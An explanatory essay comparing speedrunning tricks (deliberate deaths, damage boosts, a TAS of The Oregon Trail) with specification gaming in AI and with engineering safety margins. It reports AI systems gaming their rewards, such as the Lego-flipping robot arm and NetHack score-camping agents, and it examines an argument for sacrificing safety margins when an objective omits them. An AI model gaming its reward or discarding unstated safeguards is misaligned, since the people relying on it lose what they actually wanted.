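# Sacrificing safety margins to reach a goal, in speedruns and in AI systems

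## Speedruns, objectives and specification gaming

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible under agreed rules. The hobby took shape in the 1990s with the shooting game *Doom*, which offered target times for its levels and let players save a run as a small file of button presses that others could replay (Cook, Charity and colleagues, *We Call This Controller Skip*, 2025). Speedrun.com, the most popular speedrunning website, now holds over 5.4 million runs.

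Much of what speedrunners do to save time looks like bad play. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, they walk backwards for a good part of the run because the character moves faster that way, an example from *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021). In other games they take damage for the push it gives, let the character die, or use a programming error to pass through a wall.

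Researchers who train AI systems give a program a score to maximise, and sometimes the program gets a high score in a way that nobody wanted. This is usually called specification gaming. It looks similar to speedrunning, but whether the two are really alike depends on how each works.

### Clocks and categories

A video game advances in small steps called frames, typically about 60 a second, and reads the controller once per frame. *What is a speedrun?*, an essay from Speed Demos Archive, uses this to define speedrunning as the shortest-path problem of reaching the end in the fewest frames. With only two buttons, there are four possible inputs per frame (neither, one, the other, both), so there are 4^60, or roughly 10^36, ways to play a single second. Players know where the end is and discard most of the paths without looking at them.

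Speedrunning communities also have to decide when the clock starts and stops. TASVideos' *OptimizationMetrics* lists the common conventions. For *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), under the players' rules, the clock starts on the frame when the number 400 appears in the top right corner and stops when everything on the screen vanishes after Mario touches the axe in the last level. Other communities use a timer inside the game, and some subtract loading times. The choice of timing method can change how people play. Most *Sonic the Hedgehog* games give a larger score bonus for finishing a stage quickly, and a larger bonus takes longer to count down. Runners can ignore the countdown if they compete on the in-game timer, but it adds seconds to a run timed by a real clock.

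A category is a set of rules under which players compare speedruns of one game. Groß and colleagues single out these as popular across many games:

- **any%**: get from the defined start to the defined end by any permitted means, however little of the game that covers.
- **100%**: complete every objective first. The players of each game have to agree on what "every objective" includes.
- **glitchless**: finish without glitches, meaning behaviour of the game that its makers did not intend. Communities disagree about what counts.

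Players of each game write these rules themselves, often by poll, and volunteer moderators normally check a video of each run before it enters the rankings. *Editing A Leaderboard*, speedrun.com's guide for those moderators, advises giving every category its own objective. The rules greatly affect record times in *Super Mario Bros.* The any% record has been 4 minutes 54.299 seconds since 31 October 2026, and the glitchless record is about eight seconds slower. A third category, warpless, allows glitches but forbids the warp zones, which are shortcuts the game's makers hid in it deliberately. Its record is 18 minutes 49.972 seconds, so the warp zones save far more time than all the glitches combined.

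People set all of those records playing live, with a controller or keyboard. The author of a tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, instead uses software to work out the inputs frame by frame, and the software then plays them back. TASVideos, which archives such runs, compares the resulting file to the paper roll of a player piano. The author can advance the game one frame at a time, save its exact state, and return to that state after any mistake. A TAS competes only with other TASes, and passing one off as a live run is cheating. AI search is not usually involved. Cook and colleagues stress that people make these runs by hand, and they treat a TAS as the theoretical best case for a live run, since anyone who beat it could record the winning inputs as a new TAS. The best TAS of *Super Mario Bros.* that follows the live rules takes 4 minutes 54.265 seconds, two frames less than the human record.

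### Health, lives, checkpoints and routes

In many action games, the character has health points and loses some on contact with an enemy. When none are left, the character dies and the player loses a life. The game then restarts with full health from the last checkpoint, where it saved the player's progress (Lafond, *The complexity of speedrunning video games*, 2018). A player who runs out of lives typically has to start over.

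In an invented game level, the character begins at a gate with three health points and two lives. A hall 10 seconds' walk away has a checkpoint, a locked exit and two dead-end passages. The key to the exit is 20 seconds down the north passage, and a pair of boots that doubles walking speed is 8 seconds down the south passage.

A player who goes straight for the key needs 50 seconds: 10 to reach the hall, 20 to reach the key and 20 to come back. Fetching the boots first takes 10 + 8 + 4 + 10 + 10 = 42 seconds, because every step after the boots takes half as long. The detour adds 12 seconds and saves 20. Players call working out such an order in advance "routing". If the boots lay 15 seconds away, the detour would add 22.5 seconds to save the same 20, so an any% runner would skip them, but a 100% runner would still have to collect them.

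Routing in real games works the same way but has many more parts. In *Mega Man 2*, the player chooses the order of the stages and wins a new weapon at the end of each. Lafond gives the example of the boss Crash Man, who loses 2 health points per shot from the ordinary weapon and 20 per shot from the weapon won from Air Man. A player who beats Air Man first can win the fight with Crash Man in a tenth of the time.

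Suppose the invented level also has deadly spikes beside the key, and a character who dies reappears in the hall after three seconds, still holding the key. Going straight for the key and then jumping on the spikes takes 10 + 20 + 3 = 33 seconds. The route with the boots takes 35, so the boots no longer save time. The fastest route now involves dying once on purpose, which uses up one of the two lives.

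### The flipped brick

The objective of a speedrun is the time on the clock. An objective is a quantity that an optimiser tries to minimise or maximise. The optimiser is a person, program or trained model that searches for actions that score well on the objective. The specification of a task is everything that defines the task for the optimiser, which includes the objective, the environment the optimiser acts in and any limits that environment enforces.

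*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of its examples is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks. Its best-known example comes from robotics.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within seven and a half seconds. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. The obvious reward was one point for stacked bricks and nothing otherwise. This failed when the arm learned from scratch, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks two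 bricks, so it had no successes to learn from.

The team therefore added smaller rewards along the way. In one version the arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for completing the stack. Several drafts of these partial rewards went wrong. In one, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

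In the draft that became famous, the reward for grasping depended on the wrong reference point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its red bottom face. That face is at height zero when the brick stands upright on the table. The researchers intended the arm to raise it by lifting the brick. Turning the brick upside down also raises the face, by the brick's full height, and is much easier than grasping, lifting and placing, so the arm did that and collected the reward.

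Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. The experiment supports this view. Popov and colleagues eventually used the same kind of algorithm to train controllers that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They even got the plain reward for stacked bricks to work by starting practice attempts at points along a successful run.

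*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes specification gaming caused by a faulty reward from cases where the scoring is reasonable but the environment is too permissive. As an example of faulty scoring, it describes a 2021 competition built on the dungeon game *NetHack*, in which the official goal is to fetch an amulet from the depths and return to the surface. Agents achieve this too rarely to train on, so entrants commonly used the game's running score instead, and many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. As an example of a permissive environment, Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulated physics allowed.

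Many writers call all specification gaming "reward hacking", and Dharna and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. It helps to keep "reward hacking" for cases where an AI system exploits the reward or score used to train or test it. Dharna and colleagues conclude that foundation models, the large models trained on internet-scale data that underlie today's chatbots and coding agents, have not resolved the problem and can make it worse.

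### Where the likeness holds

The player on the spikes and the robot arm that flipped its brick both did what scored best, and an onlooker would not have expected either action. Neither made a mistake in the sense of failing at the stated objective.

Speedrunners also profit from gaps between what a designer intended and what the rules allow. Speed Demos Archive gives the example of a sliding-block puzzle in which the player must get a red block out through the only exit in as few moves as possible. Nothing prevents the other blocks from leaving first, and letting them out saves a move. The puzzle works as programmed, but its author never thought about the other blocks. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the false assumptions in an AI task's specification are likewise mostly details that never occurred to the designer, and a capable enough optimiser may find them where a weaker one would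 have reached the intended solution.

Neither field has a sharp test for telling a brilliant solution from a broken one. *Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a short forum post, compares the blurred line between playing a game very well and breaking it to the one between an agent doing its task and breaking the simulation. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that helped it win the game but was so odd that, as one of its developers later recalled, professionals suspected the operator had made an error. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped brick on a single spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to divide it. The blog Cold Takes takes a more favourable view and likens the hunt for exploitable oddities in games to scientific discovery.

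A deliberate death in an any% run is not specification gaming by the definition above, because it does not defeat the intention of the people who set the task. The researchers who wrote the brick-stacking reward wanted a stack of bricks and did not get one. The people who write the rules of an any% category want the fastest permitted route to the end, and a player who dies to save time gives them that. The game's designers may have meant death as a punishment, but they did not set the speedrunner's task, so the death resembles specification gaming only to a viewer who judges the run by the designers' intentions. A closer parallel is a new trick that satisfies the rules but removes most of what the players enjoyed about the category. Players usually respond by opening another category without the trick.

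This difference does not depend on whether the optimiser is a person or a machine. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses a video game only to test a learning algorithm has no reason to mind a loophole, because the agent was supposed to find a way to a high score and did. The speedrunning community is in the same position. A loophole becomes a problem when someone needs what the score was meant to represent, and this applies to human optimisers too, as with the copied homework.

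The cases also differ in that a speedrunner knows how the designers expected the game to go and deliberately departs from it. The *NetHack* agents, as Dharna and colleagues note, had no information that anyone disapproved of their camping; their only guide was the score. That may not be true of a language model, which can read its instructions and was trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want.

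The two records are also hard to compare because speedrunners and AI agents often have different actions available to them. Speedrunners may use anything the game accepts. In *Resident Evil 7*, they open the graphics menu several times during a run to change the frame rate limit. Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing AI agent that has had the settings menu among its available actions. Researchers usually expect such agents to avoid glitches, and often restrict them to ordinary moves. An agent that has never used a speedrunner's trick may therefore have lacked the actions needed to perform it.

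## What a safety margin protects, and when it is only apparent

In the invented level with the spikes, the player dies on purpose and gives up one of two lives. Whether that loss matters depends on what the second life was for. Engineers have had to explain why they build reserves into bridges and ships, and their reasons help distinguish a reserve that protects something from one that only appears to.

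### What engineers mean by a margin

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* defines a safety reserve as the gap between actual conditions and the conditions that would cause failure. His *Safe Design* (2006) describes two ways to set the size of that gap. Engineers can multiply the expected load by a safety factor, so with a factor of 2, a bridge whose heaviest load will be 40 tonnes is built to carry 80. They can also add a safety margin, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft in flight. Health points in a game work by addition too, since a character who has three points and loses one per hit can survive two hits. Here, "safety margin" means any reserve kept between the present state and failure, including spare lives, food and lifeboats.

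Reserves are only one way to make something safe. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the engineering literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. A checkpoint in a game resembles a safe-fail device because it limits what the player loses by failing. If a dead character reappears three seconds later with the key still in hand, the health that would have prevented the death protected very little.

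Hansson reports that standard accounts of structural engineering list five things a safety factor should compensate for: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Decision theorists would call the first two risk, because engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with probabilities. The other three are gaps or mistakes in the engineers' own knowledge, which decision theorists call uncertainty. Hansson points out that it would be hard to correct a calculation for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong.

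Even when variation has been measured, the probability of extreme values is hard to estimate. Suppose tests of a material show an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Two common bell-like curves, the gamma and the lognormal, fit those figures about equally well, and both put roughly 32% of pieces below a strength of 95. Below 60, the gamma curve gives about 1.5 pieces in a million and the lognormal about 0.2, a sevenfold difference that no ordinary test programme would detect. Hansson cites this problem as a major reason engineers often use safety factors where they would, in theory, prefer probabilities.

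Safety margins also use resources that could go toward something else. Hansson's encyclopedia entry uses trees as an example. A thick trunk survives storms even after insects have damaged it, but a tree that puts less into its trunk can grow taller and get more light. Engineers who add steel to a bridge face the same trade-off, and so do players who stop to pick up health.

### Four things a reserve may protect

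*The Oregon Trail*, an educational game released for the Apple II in 1985, illustrates most of the uses of a reserve. The player leads a party of five by ox wagon from Independence, Missouri, to the Willamette Valley in Oregon. Before leaving, the player buys food, oxen, clothing, bullets and spare parts, and on the way sets the pace and the daily ration. People fall ill, wagons break and supplies are lost in river crossings. In June 2015 adelikat submitted a tool-assisted run of the game to TASVideos as *Submission #4727*. It takes 8 minutes 24.63 seconds, and its stated aim is "fastest time, regardless of final score".

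The wagon holds 2,000 pounds of food when the player shops. In the TASVideos discussion of the run, adelikat mentions buying 1,989 pounds because that saved three frames, a twentieth of a second. The party never ran out of food, so the other eleven pounds were only an apparent safety margin and leaving them out made no difference to the journey.

**Some unused reserves are needed later to reach the goal.** Another poster asked whether buying less food would have saved time. Buying less than a thousand pounds would have saved two frames, because there would have been one fewer digit to type, but adelikat answered that the run needed that much food. Early in the journey most of the food sits unused in the wagon, like the eleven pounds, but the party eats it later.

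**A reserve can protect something that people value but the objective omits.** The 1985 version made players name four companions. Its lead designer, Bouchard, recalls in *Including Humans in the Design* that a principal goal was to keep all of them alive and healthy. He thinks this gave many players a strong emotional stake in the outcome. A speedrun's clock stops on arrival, however many companions are still alive. Bridges raise the same issue. Hansson notes that designers are traditionally held responsible for a collapse, but mostly not for people who jump from the bridge or throw things at the traffic below. A high railing adds nothing to the weight a bridge can carry, so a program told to minimise cost for a given load would leave it out.

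A safety margin can protect against hazards nobody has identified. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded. Because people believed it could not sink, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson asks what a naval engineer should do if a shipbuilder produced a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, and a cost-benefit analysis showed that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, people will drown. Möller, Hansson and colleagues (2018), in *Handbook of Safety Principles*, argue more generally that cost-benefit analysis helps to rank known problems but does little to prepare for unidentified ones.

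Only the eleven pounds of food can be removed without any loss. An optimiser, and anyone watching it, will have difficulty telling that food from a real safeguard, because lifeboats also go unused on an uneventful crossing.

### The argument for using the margin up

The case for giving up a margin can be put as a short argument, in which X is whatever the optimiser is trying to improve:

1. The objective counts only X.
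2. The margin makes no difference to X in the situations that will arise.
3. Using the margin up improves X.
4. No binding rule forbids using it up.

So the best plan uses it up.

The conclusion follows from the premises because removing the margin from any permitted plan improves X without worsening anything else that affects X. Since the objective counts only X, the plan that kept the margin was not the best one. The changed plan can fairly be called "rational" if the word means only "best for the given objective". A runner who sacrifices an imaginary family and a shipping line that leaves off the lifeboats may both be acting rationally in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether either should have had that objective.

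Premise 1, that the objective counts only X, is often true of the objective but not of the people who chose it, who also wanted many things they took for granted. In that case the argument still identifies the best plan for the objective, but it gives those people no reason to want that plan carried out. Speedrunning fits the premise best, because the players do want the least time, but even there it does not quite hold. The TASVideos judge, Noxxa, noted that adelikat had chosen to play as a banker, which is in effect the easiest difficulty setting. Under the site's guidelines, a run on the hardest setting could replace adelikat's even if it were slower.

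The claim that the margin makes no difference to X is a forecast, and a forecast is only as good as the model behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), argue that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the condition that its main argument is correct. The full probability has two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(failure | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

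Suppose a report puts the chance that a ship sinks on a given voyage at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has one chance in a thousand of resting on a serious mistake, and that a ship approved by mistake sinks once in a thousand voyages. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure and accounts for almost all the danger. Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that their argument failed and the reported figure should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate for this ship about a hundredfold.

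Experience is a poor check on the forecast when several defences overlap. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents for decades, observed that breaking one of several redundant defences has no immediate, visible effect. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes a ferry accident at Zeebrugge that people in different parts of a shipping company had unknowingly made possible. Their decisions about loading, passenger numbers and schedules each made sense as a way to keep costs down, but none of these people could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used. A manager who drops a precaution and sees nothing happen has learned only that it was unnecessary while every other precaution held.

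Plenty of everyday evidence supports premise 3, that using up the margin improves X. Hansson cites research on drivers who drove faster or braked later once they had cars with better brakes. But getting rid of a reserve can take time, and the reserve may be useful while it remains unspent. Cash in a drawer earns nothing until somebody spends it, but good health already saves time if a healthy party travels with fewer interruptions. The gain has to be measured over the whole plan, including the time spent getting rid of the reserve.

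The last premise, that no binding rule forbids it, is usually the easiest to check and perhaps the easiest to misread. Rasmussen points out that workers practically never follow written instructions to the letter, because the writers could not foresee every local circumstance. Civil servants can even strike by doing exactly what the rules require. If that is enough to disrupt an office, much of what people there expect of each other is unwritten, so a missing prohibition is weak evidence of permission. Speedrunners have had the same problem and have had to turn some of their unwritten expectations into rules.

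### Letting the family die

In *The Oregon Trail*, as Bouchard explains in *Imagining the New Design*, the days pass on their own and the journey pauses when something serious happens. An illness in the family therefore slows the run, and the companions do nothing to make it faster. For an early version of the run, adelikat set the fastest pace and the smallest ration so that the other four would die early. The leader would then travel alone on full rations, with plenty of food and nobody else to fall ill.

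The plan turned out to be slower because the family took a long time to die, and meanwhile the party's poor health led to one mishap after another. adelikat found that good health improves the odds for events of every kind, because the game's probability calculation doesn't distinguish health-related events from others.

He did the opposite in the finished run. The party still travels at the fastest pace, but it eats full rations, using food bought at the start with the banker's money. It takes the shortest route, never hunts, and pays to avoid a slow rafting scene at the end. When TASVideos published the run in July 2015, it credited the time to "good management of the resources".

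Premise 2 was the one that failed. The margin appeared to be the family's four lives, and adelikat was right that these did not count toward the finishing time. But he could end those lives only by running down the party's health, and the finishing time depended on that health through a connection nobody would guess from the game's theme. Bouchard's design keeps one running measure of health for the whole party alongside the individual illnesses, and weather, rations and pace all raise or lower it over time.

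adelikat could find this out cheaply. The game's random numbers start from the same value every time, and he could reload a saved state, so a wrong forecast cost him some work and nothing more. An engineer who leaves out the lifeboats may get to test the forecast only once.

adelikat gives no time for the abandoned version, so the size of the difference is unknown. He had also tried only starving the companions. A forum poster suggested drowning them instead, since a failed river crossing ends halfway over and might even be quicker than a successful one. adelikat replied that a failed crossing usually loses all or nearly all of the food and only rarely drowns anyone, but he admitted that he had not fully considered the idea and that it might be worth looking into. Nobody has shown that finishing in 8 minutes 24.63 seconds requires keeping the family alive. Pursuing a fast time protected the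 companions only because the game happens to link health with luck, and if its river crossings drowned people but left the food, the fastest run might well involve drowning them.

### The same family under other objectives

Whether the companions are worth keeping depends on the player's goal. In *Is there a "perfect game" of Oregon Trail?* (2025), ersatz_cats worked out how to get the highest possible score in the Apple II version. Each survivor who arrives in good health is worth 500 points, and starting as a farmer, the hardest setting, triples the total. Four healthy companions therefore add 6,000 points to a farmer's score. The leader, the wagon and the most cash a farmer can have left add another 1,866.

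While preparing for that, ersatz_cats also wanted to see how much of a single item the wagon could hold. The leader's four companions made this harder, because five people on full rations eat 15 pounds of food a day while one person eats three, and hunting to feed the other four uses up days and bullets. So ersatz_cats bought no food, rested outside Independence for 27 days until the companions starved, and then bought 2,000 pounds of food for the leader, who cannot fall ill or die while any of the others is alive. This is almost the same plan that adelikat abandoned. It worked here because nobody was timing it and the wagon was standing still, safe from accidents on the trail.

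Speedrunners of the later DOS version have a category called Death%, in which the run ends when the whole party is dead. surdoskunk's guide *How to Speedrun The Oregon Trail* (2022) advises buying no food or bullets and then repeatedly choosing to hunt. The party can't hunt without bullets, but a day still passes with each attempt and everyone gets hungrier.

| Objective | What the player does with the companions | Why |
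|---|---|---|
| Least time to Oregon (adelikat) | Feeds them well | Poor health brings mishaps that cost time |
| Highest score (ersatz_cats) | Brings all four to Oregon in good health | Each is worth 500 points before the multiplier |
| Largest stock of one item (ersatz_cats) | Starves them before setting out | One person eats a fifth as much as five |
| Least time until everyone is dead (surdoskunk) | Starves them along with the leader | Their deaths are the goal |

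surdoskunk's advice for ordinary races to Oregon shows how a runner can make premise 2 true. A banker should buy nine yoke of oxen and 2,000 pounds of food, and a perfect run will not rely on spare parts, clothing or bullets. On a real journey spare parts are an obvious precaution, since wagons break. But these races depend heavily on luck, and the guide tells runners to restart when the luck is bad. Only the best attempt goes on the leaderboard. An attempt in which a wheel broke early would probably have been abandoned even with a spare wheel in the wagon, so the spare protects runs that were never going to count. A settler with one wagon could not reason like that.

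### How the forum took it

The members of TASVideos found the family plan very funny. Before judging the run, Noxxa wrote that they had never laughed so hard at a description of a TAS strategy, and that the way players set aside morals and decency for speed was sometimes hilarious. adelikat congratulated the member who suggested drowning on a plan for family sacrifice "even more laughably horrible" than his own. The few complaints were about other things. Several members thought the banker made the game too easy, and many voted "meh" on whether the run was entertaining. On the second page of the thread, one member asked for a run that aimed at the highest score.

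The joke depends on everyone on the forum knowing that a parent is supposed to keep the children alive, and that the timer didn't measure this. They could laugh because the children were a few lines of text on a green screen and everyone had agreed beforehand that only the time mattered. Their amusement is therefore poor evidence of how they would treat a margin that protected a real person.

The story also changed in the retelling. Noxxa's forum signature quotes a later joke by adelikat, who says that in *The Oregon Trail* he sacrificed his own family to save time. In fact, he tried to, but it was slower. Anyone who uses such anecdotes as evidence of what fast play requires should check them against the submitted run.

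## Spending health to save time

In *The Oregon Trail*, poor health slowed the wagon, so adelikat's fastest run kept the whole party well fed. In many action games, a character with one health point left runs as fast as one with sixteen, and low health matters only because the next hit may kill. The SDA Knowledge Base's *Generic techniques*, a guide by and for speedrunners, calls health "a currency" and advises spending it wherever that speeds up the game. One common way is the damage boost, in which the player takes damage on purpose to save time.

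### Hitting a bat to clear a wall

Early in *Castlevania*, a 1980s action game for the Nintendo Entertainment System, the vampire hunter Simon Belmont reaches a wall he cannot jump over. The intended route goes down a staircase, through an underground passage where he has to fight or dodge fishmen, and back up on the far side. Speedrunners use a bat to get over the wall instead. Lafond describes how the player jumps towards the wall, turns Simon round in mid-air so that his back is to it, and lands on a passing bat. The hit throws Simon backwards onto the ledge. He loses 2 of his 16 health points and saves 30 to 40 seconds.

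This push is called knock-back, and it is no faster than walking. TASVideos' *Damage dealing tricks* gives Simon's horizontal speed as one pixel per frame whether he is walking, jumping or flying backwards, and he also loses a moment on impact and another on landing. On open ground, a hit therefore loses time as well as health. At the wall, a hit is worth taking because it works as a second jump, lifting Simon up to 14 pixels above the point where the bat hit him and carrying him further right than a jump from the ground could.

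The same hit also makes Simon briefly invulnerable, which is the other reason players take damage on purpose. He cannot be hurt while he is in the air. When he lands, a timer starts at 48 and drops by one every two frames, so he can walk through enemies for another 96 frames, or about 1.6 seconds. At one pixel per frame, he covers more than a third of the screen in that time. In the *Mega Man* games, players take a hit that removes a few health points and use the invulnerability to cross spikes that normally kill at a touch.

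Players also take damage on purpose to make a trick easier. Castlevania Speedrunning's *Cv1/level1*, a guide to the opening level, recommends that newcomers stand on one exact pixel and let a bat hit them before they attempt the jump. They don't need this extra hit to get over the wall, but Simon's landing gives them a fixed moment from which to time everything that follows. Experts can skip the extra hit by using a stopwatch, an item that freezes enemies, on the first frame of the room. This delays the first bat just enough for them to jump off it. It saves about four more seconds, but a player who is one frame late cannot use that bat.

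Damage can also save time in a third way, by interrupting a movement. In *Time Diver: Eon Man*, an unreleased Nintendo game, every jump is equally high. According to the notes for a tool-assisted run on TASVideos, taking damage is the only way to cut a jump short, so many of the faster ways to move involve getting hurt. In *Max Payne Advance*, the hero can dive in slow motion, and the game raises his speed from a normal maximum of about 1.66 to 6 so that he still seems to move normally. If he dives into an exploding mine, the slow motion stops but he briefly keeps the higher speed. toca, who submitted a run of the game to TASVideos in 2025, considers this more a cancelled animation than a damage boost.

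Designers sometimes intend players to use damage boosts. In the shooting game *Quake* (1996), a player can rocket-jump by firing a rocket at the floor while jumping. The blast hurts the character but throws it far higher than an ordinary jump. Quake done Quick (QdQ), a team that recorded speedruns of the game, also used rockets for sideways speed. In *From whence came that rocket?*, the team says the trick uses up "excess health and armor" and points to a well in the older game *Doom* that its makers meant players to reach by firing a rocket into a nearby wall. QdQ's *No Pain, No Gain* (2017), a republished article from before the release of *Quake II*, mentions reports that the developer, id Software, was deliberately building such shortcuts into the new game. GamesRadar's *The secret game modes YOU invented* notes that even computer-controlled opponents could rocket-jump by *Quake III*.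 Valve made the move a key part of how one character class plays in *Team Fortress 2*, according to Momentum Mod's *Rocket Jump*.

### A knapsack that the player can partly empty

A long game may offer more hits that save time than a character can survive, so the player has to choose among them. Lafond turned that choice into a mathematical problem. He assumes that the player already knows an ordinary way to finish, and he treats a stage as an ordered list of events, each of which the player can take or skip. Each event has two numbers, the damage *d* it does and the time *t* it saves. Both numbers are negative for a refill, because it restores health and takes time. Lafond calls refills "chicken events", after the chicken hidden in the walls of Castlevania's castle.

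Health starts at a maximum, *hp*, and can never rise above it. It must stay above zero after every event the player takes. The aim is to choose the events that save the most time in total.

Without refills, choosing which damage to take to save time is the knapsack problem, a standard computer science problem of picking the most valuable set of objects that fits within a bag's weight limit. Here damage is the weight, time saved is the value, and health sets the limit. Collecting a refill takes time but frees some of the bag's capacity. The order of events then matters, unlike in the ordinary knapsack problem, because a refill such as chicken does nothing for a character at full health.

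Take a short invented stage. The character starts with 10 health points, which is also the maximum, and meets five events in this order:

| Event | Effect on health | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | saves 12 s |
| B | −5 | saves 10 s |
| Refill | +6 | loses 5 s |
| C | −6 | saves 15 s |
| D | −3 | saves 4 s |

The best plan takes A, B, the refill and C, and skips D. Health falls from 10 to 6 and then to 1, rises to 7 with the refill, and falls back to 1. The player saves 12 + 10 − 5 + 15 = 32 seconds.

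Without the refill, the most time the runner can save is 22 seconds, by taking A and B. A and C are the two largest savings, but together they would do exactly 10 damage and kill the character. The refill loses five seconds but raises the total saved by ten.

A more cautious player might skip B and reach the refill with 6 health points. The refill restores up to six points, but two are wasted because health cannot rise above 10. This player then has enough health for both C and D, but saves only 26 seconds.

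Five events give only 32 combinations, few enough to check by hand. For longer stages Lafond adapts the usual method for knapsack problems, which fills in a table one event at a time. The entry H(i, t) is the most health the player can have after the first i events, having saved exactly t seconds. Each entry comes from the row before:

H(i, t) = min{ hp, max{ H(i − 1, t), H(i − 1, t − tᵢ) − dᵢ } }

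Here dᵢ is the damage from event i, and tᵢ is the time it saves. The first option inside the max is for a player who skips the event and keeps the same time and health. The second is for a player who takes the event, who had saved tᵢ fewer seconds before it and loses dᵢ health. The max gives the option that leaves more health, and the min applies the upper limit.

The table starts with H(0, 0) = hp, and impossible combinations count as minus infinity. An entry that falls to zero or below should also count as impossible. The printed formula omits this check, but the model's rules require it, because without it a dead character could regain health by eating a chicken and continue.

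In the example, there are two ways to have saved exactly 22 seconds by the time the player has passed C, the fourth event. Taking only A and B leaves 1 health point. Taking A, the refill and C leaves 4. The formula compares them:

H(4, 22) = min{ 10, max{ H(3, 22), H(3, 7) − 6 } } = min{ 10, max{ 1, 10 − 6 } } = 4

The method can discard the plan that leaves 1 point, because a player with 4 points can do everything later that a player with 1 point can. After the last event, the answer is the largest time whose entry is still above zero. Here that is 32 seconds, with H(5, 32) = 1.

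### How hard the planning is

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every case quickly. Damage boosting is at least as hard, since it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. However, Lafond's results are mostly encouraging for games of a realistic size.

The number of steps in the table method grows no faster than n²T, where n is the number of events and T is the largest time saving from any single event. Suppose a game has 100 events that each save at most 30 seconds, or 1,800 frames. Then n²T is 18 million, which an ordinary computer can handle in moments, whereas trying every combination of events would mean checking about 10^30 of them. The method's weakness is that the table grows with T, so recording the same times in billionths of a second would make it enormous.

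Rounding the times avoids this problem. The player chooses an acceptable error, say 1%, and the calculation finds a plan that saves at least 99% as much time as the best possible plan. The number of steps then depends on the number of events and the acceptable error, but not on how large the times are.

Lafond also gives a method for games with few kinds of damage and few refills, however long the stages are. It tries every combination of refills. Between two refills, only the number of hits of each size remains to be chosen, because among hits that do equal damage, the player should always take those that save the most time. The number of steps grows very quickly with the number of damage sizes and refills, but only moderately with the number of events. The problem becomes harder if the player may also refill health by losing a life.

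Real games fit the model imperfectly, because one choice often changes how much health the next one uses. In *Eon Man*, a robot dog near the end of one stage drops a health refill only if the player has fewer than 8 health points, so the refill depends on earlier damage. The creators of a recent tool-assisted run of *Castlevania* on TASVideos had to plan health in one late stage together with ammunition, the number of enemies killed, the enemies' movements and the slowdown that occurs when the console has too much to process. Their search program made on the order of 10^11 attempts over the whole project but found no improvement in any boss fight.

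Lafond acknowledges that the fast methods ignore aspects of games such as branching paths. Groß and colleagues found only a few attempts to plan speedruns by algorithm, and they cite a route planner for the racing game *TrackMania Nations Forever* as a rare case that improved leaderboard times. For *Max Payne Advance*, toca spent two weeks working out by hand which weapons, ammunition and painkillers were worth collecting. The model is therefore more useful for understanding why runners spend health than for finding record routes.

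### The price of one more health point

In the invented stage, the player skips D for lack of health. The time that one more health point would save is an example of a shadow price, which Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) defines as the change in the best achievable result when a limit rises by one unit. If a factory could earn 8 with 5 hours of machine time and 10 with 6 hours, the shadow price of an hour would be 2.

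For the stage above, raising both the starting and the maximum health from 10 to 11 saves no time at all. Raising them to 12 doesn't help either. At 13 the player can finally afford D as well, and the total rises by 4 seconds. The table lists the health levels around 10, and then every higher level at which the best total improves:

| Starting and maximum health | Best plan | Time saved | Health at the end |
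|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A, refill, C | 22 s | 3 |
| 10 | A, B, refill, C | 32 s | 1 |
| 11 | A, B, refill, C | 32 s | 2 |
| 12 | A, B, refill, C | 32 s | 3 |
| 13 | A, B, refill, C, D | 36 s | 1 |
| 16 | A, B, C | 37 s | 1 |
| 19 | A, B, C, D | 41 s | 1 |

From 16 points upwards the refill drops out of the plan, because the character can survive the large hits without stopping to eat.

Having 11 health points instead of 10 saves no time, while having 9 adds 10 seconds. A single shadow price describes this badly. The Brown lecture compares the shadow price to a derivative, which suits changes such as 5,000 to 5,001, where one unit makes a small and fairly steady difference. A ten-point health bar changes in large steps, and so does the time saved.

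Economists and mathematicians have proposed other definitions for such cases. Mukherjee and Chatterjee (2003), in *The Marginal Unit Shadow Price*, introduce a price for resources that change only in discrete steps. *A shadow price in integer programming for management decision* (1988) proposes a price based on averages instead of the effect of the next unit. For a runner with 10 health points, three more would save 4 seconds, an average of 1⅓ seconds each, and no larger number of extra points gives a better average. The runner should be willing to lose almost 4 seconds to get three extra points, but no time to get only one.

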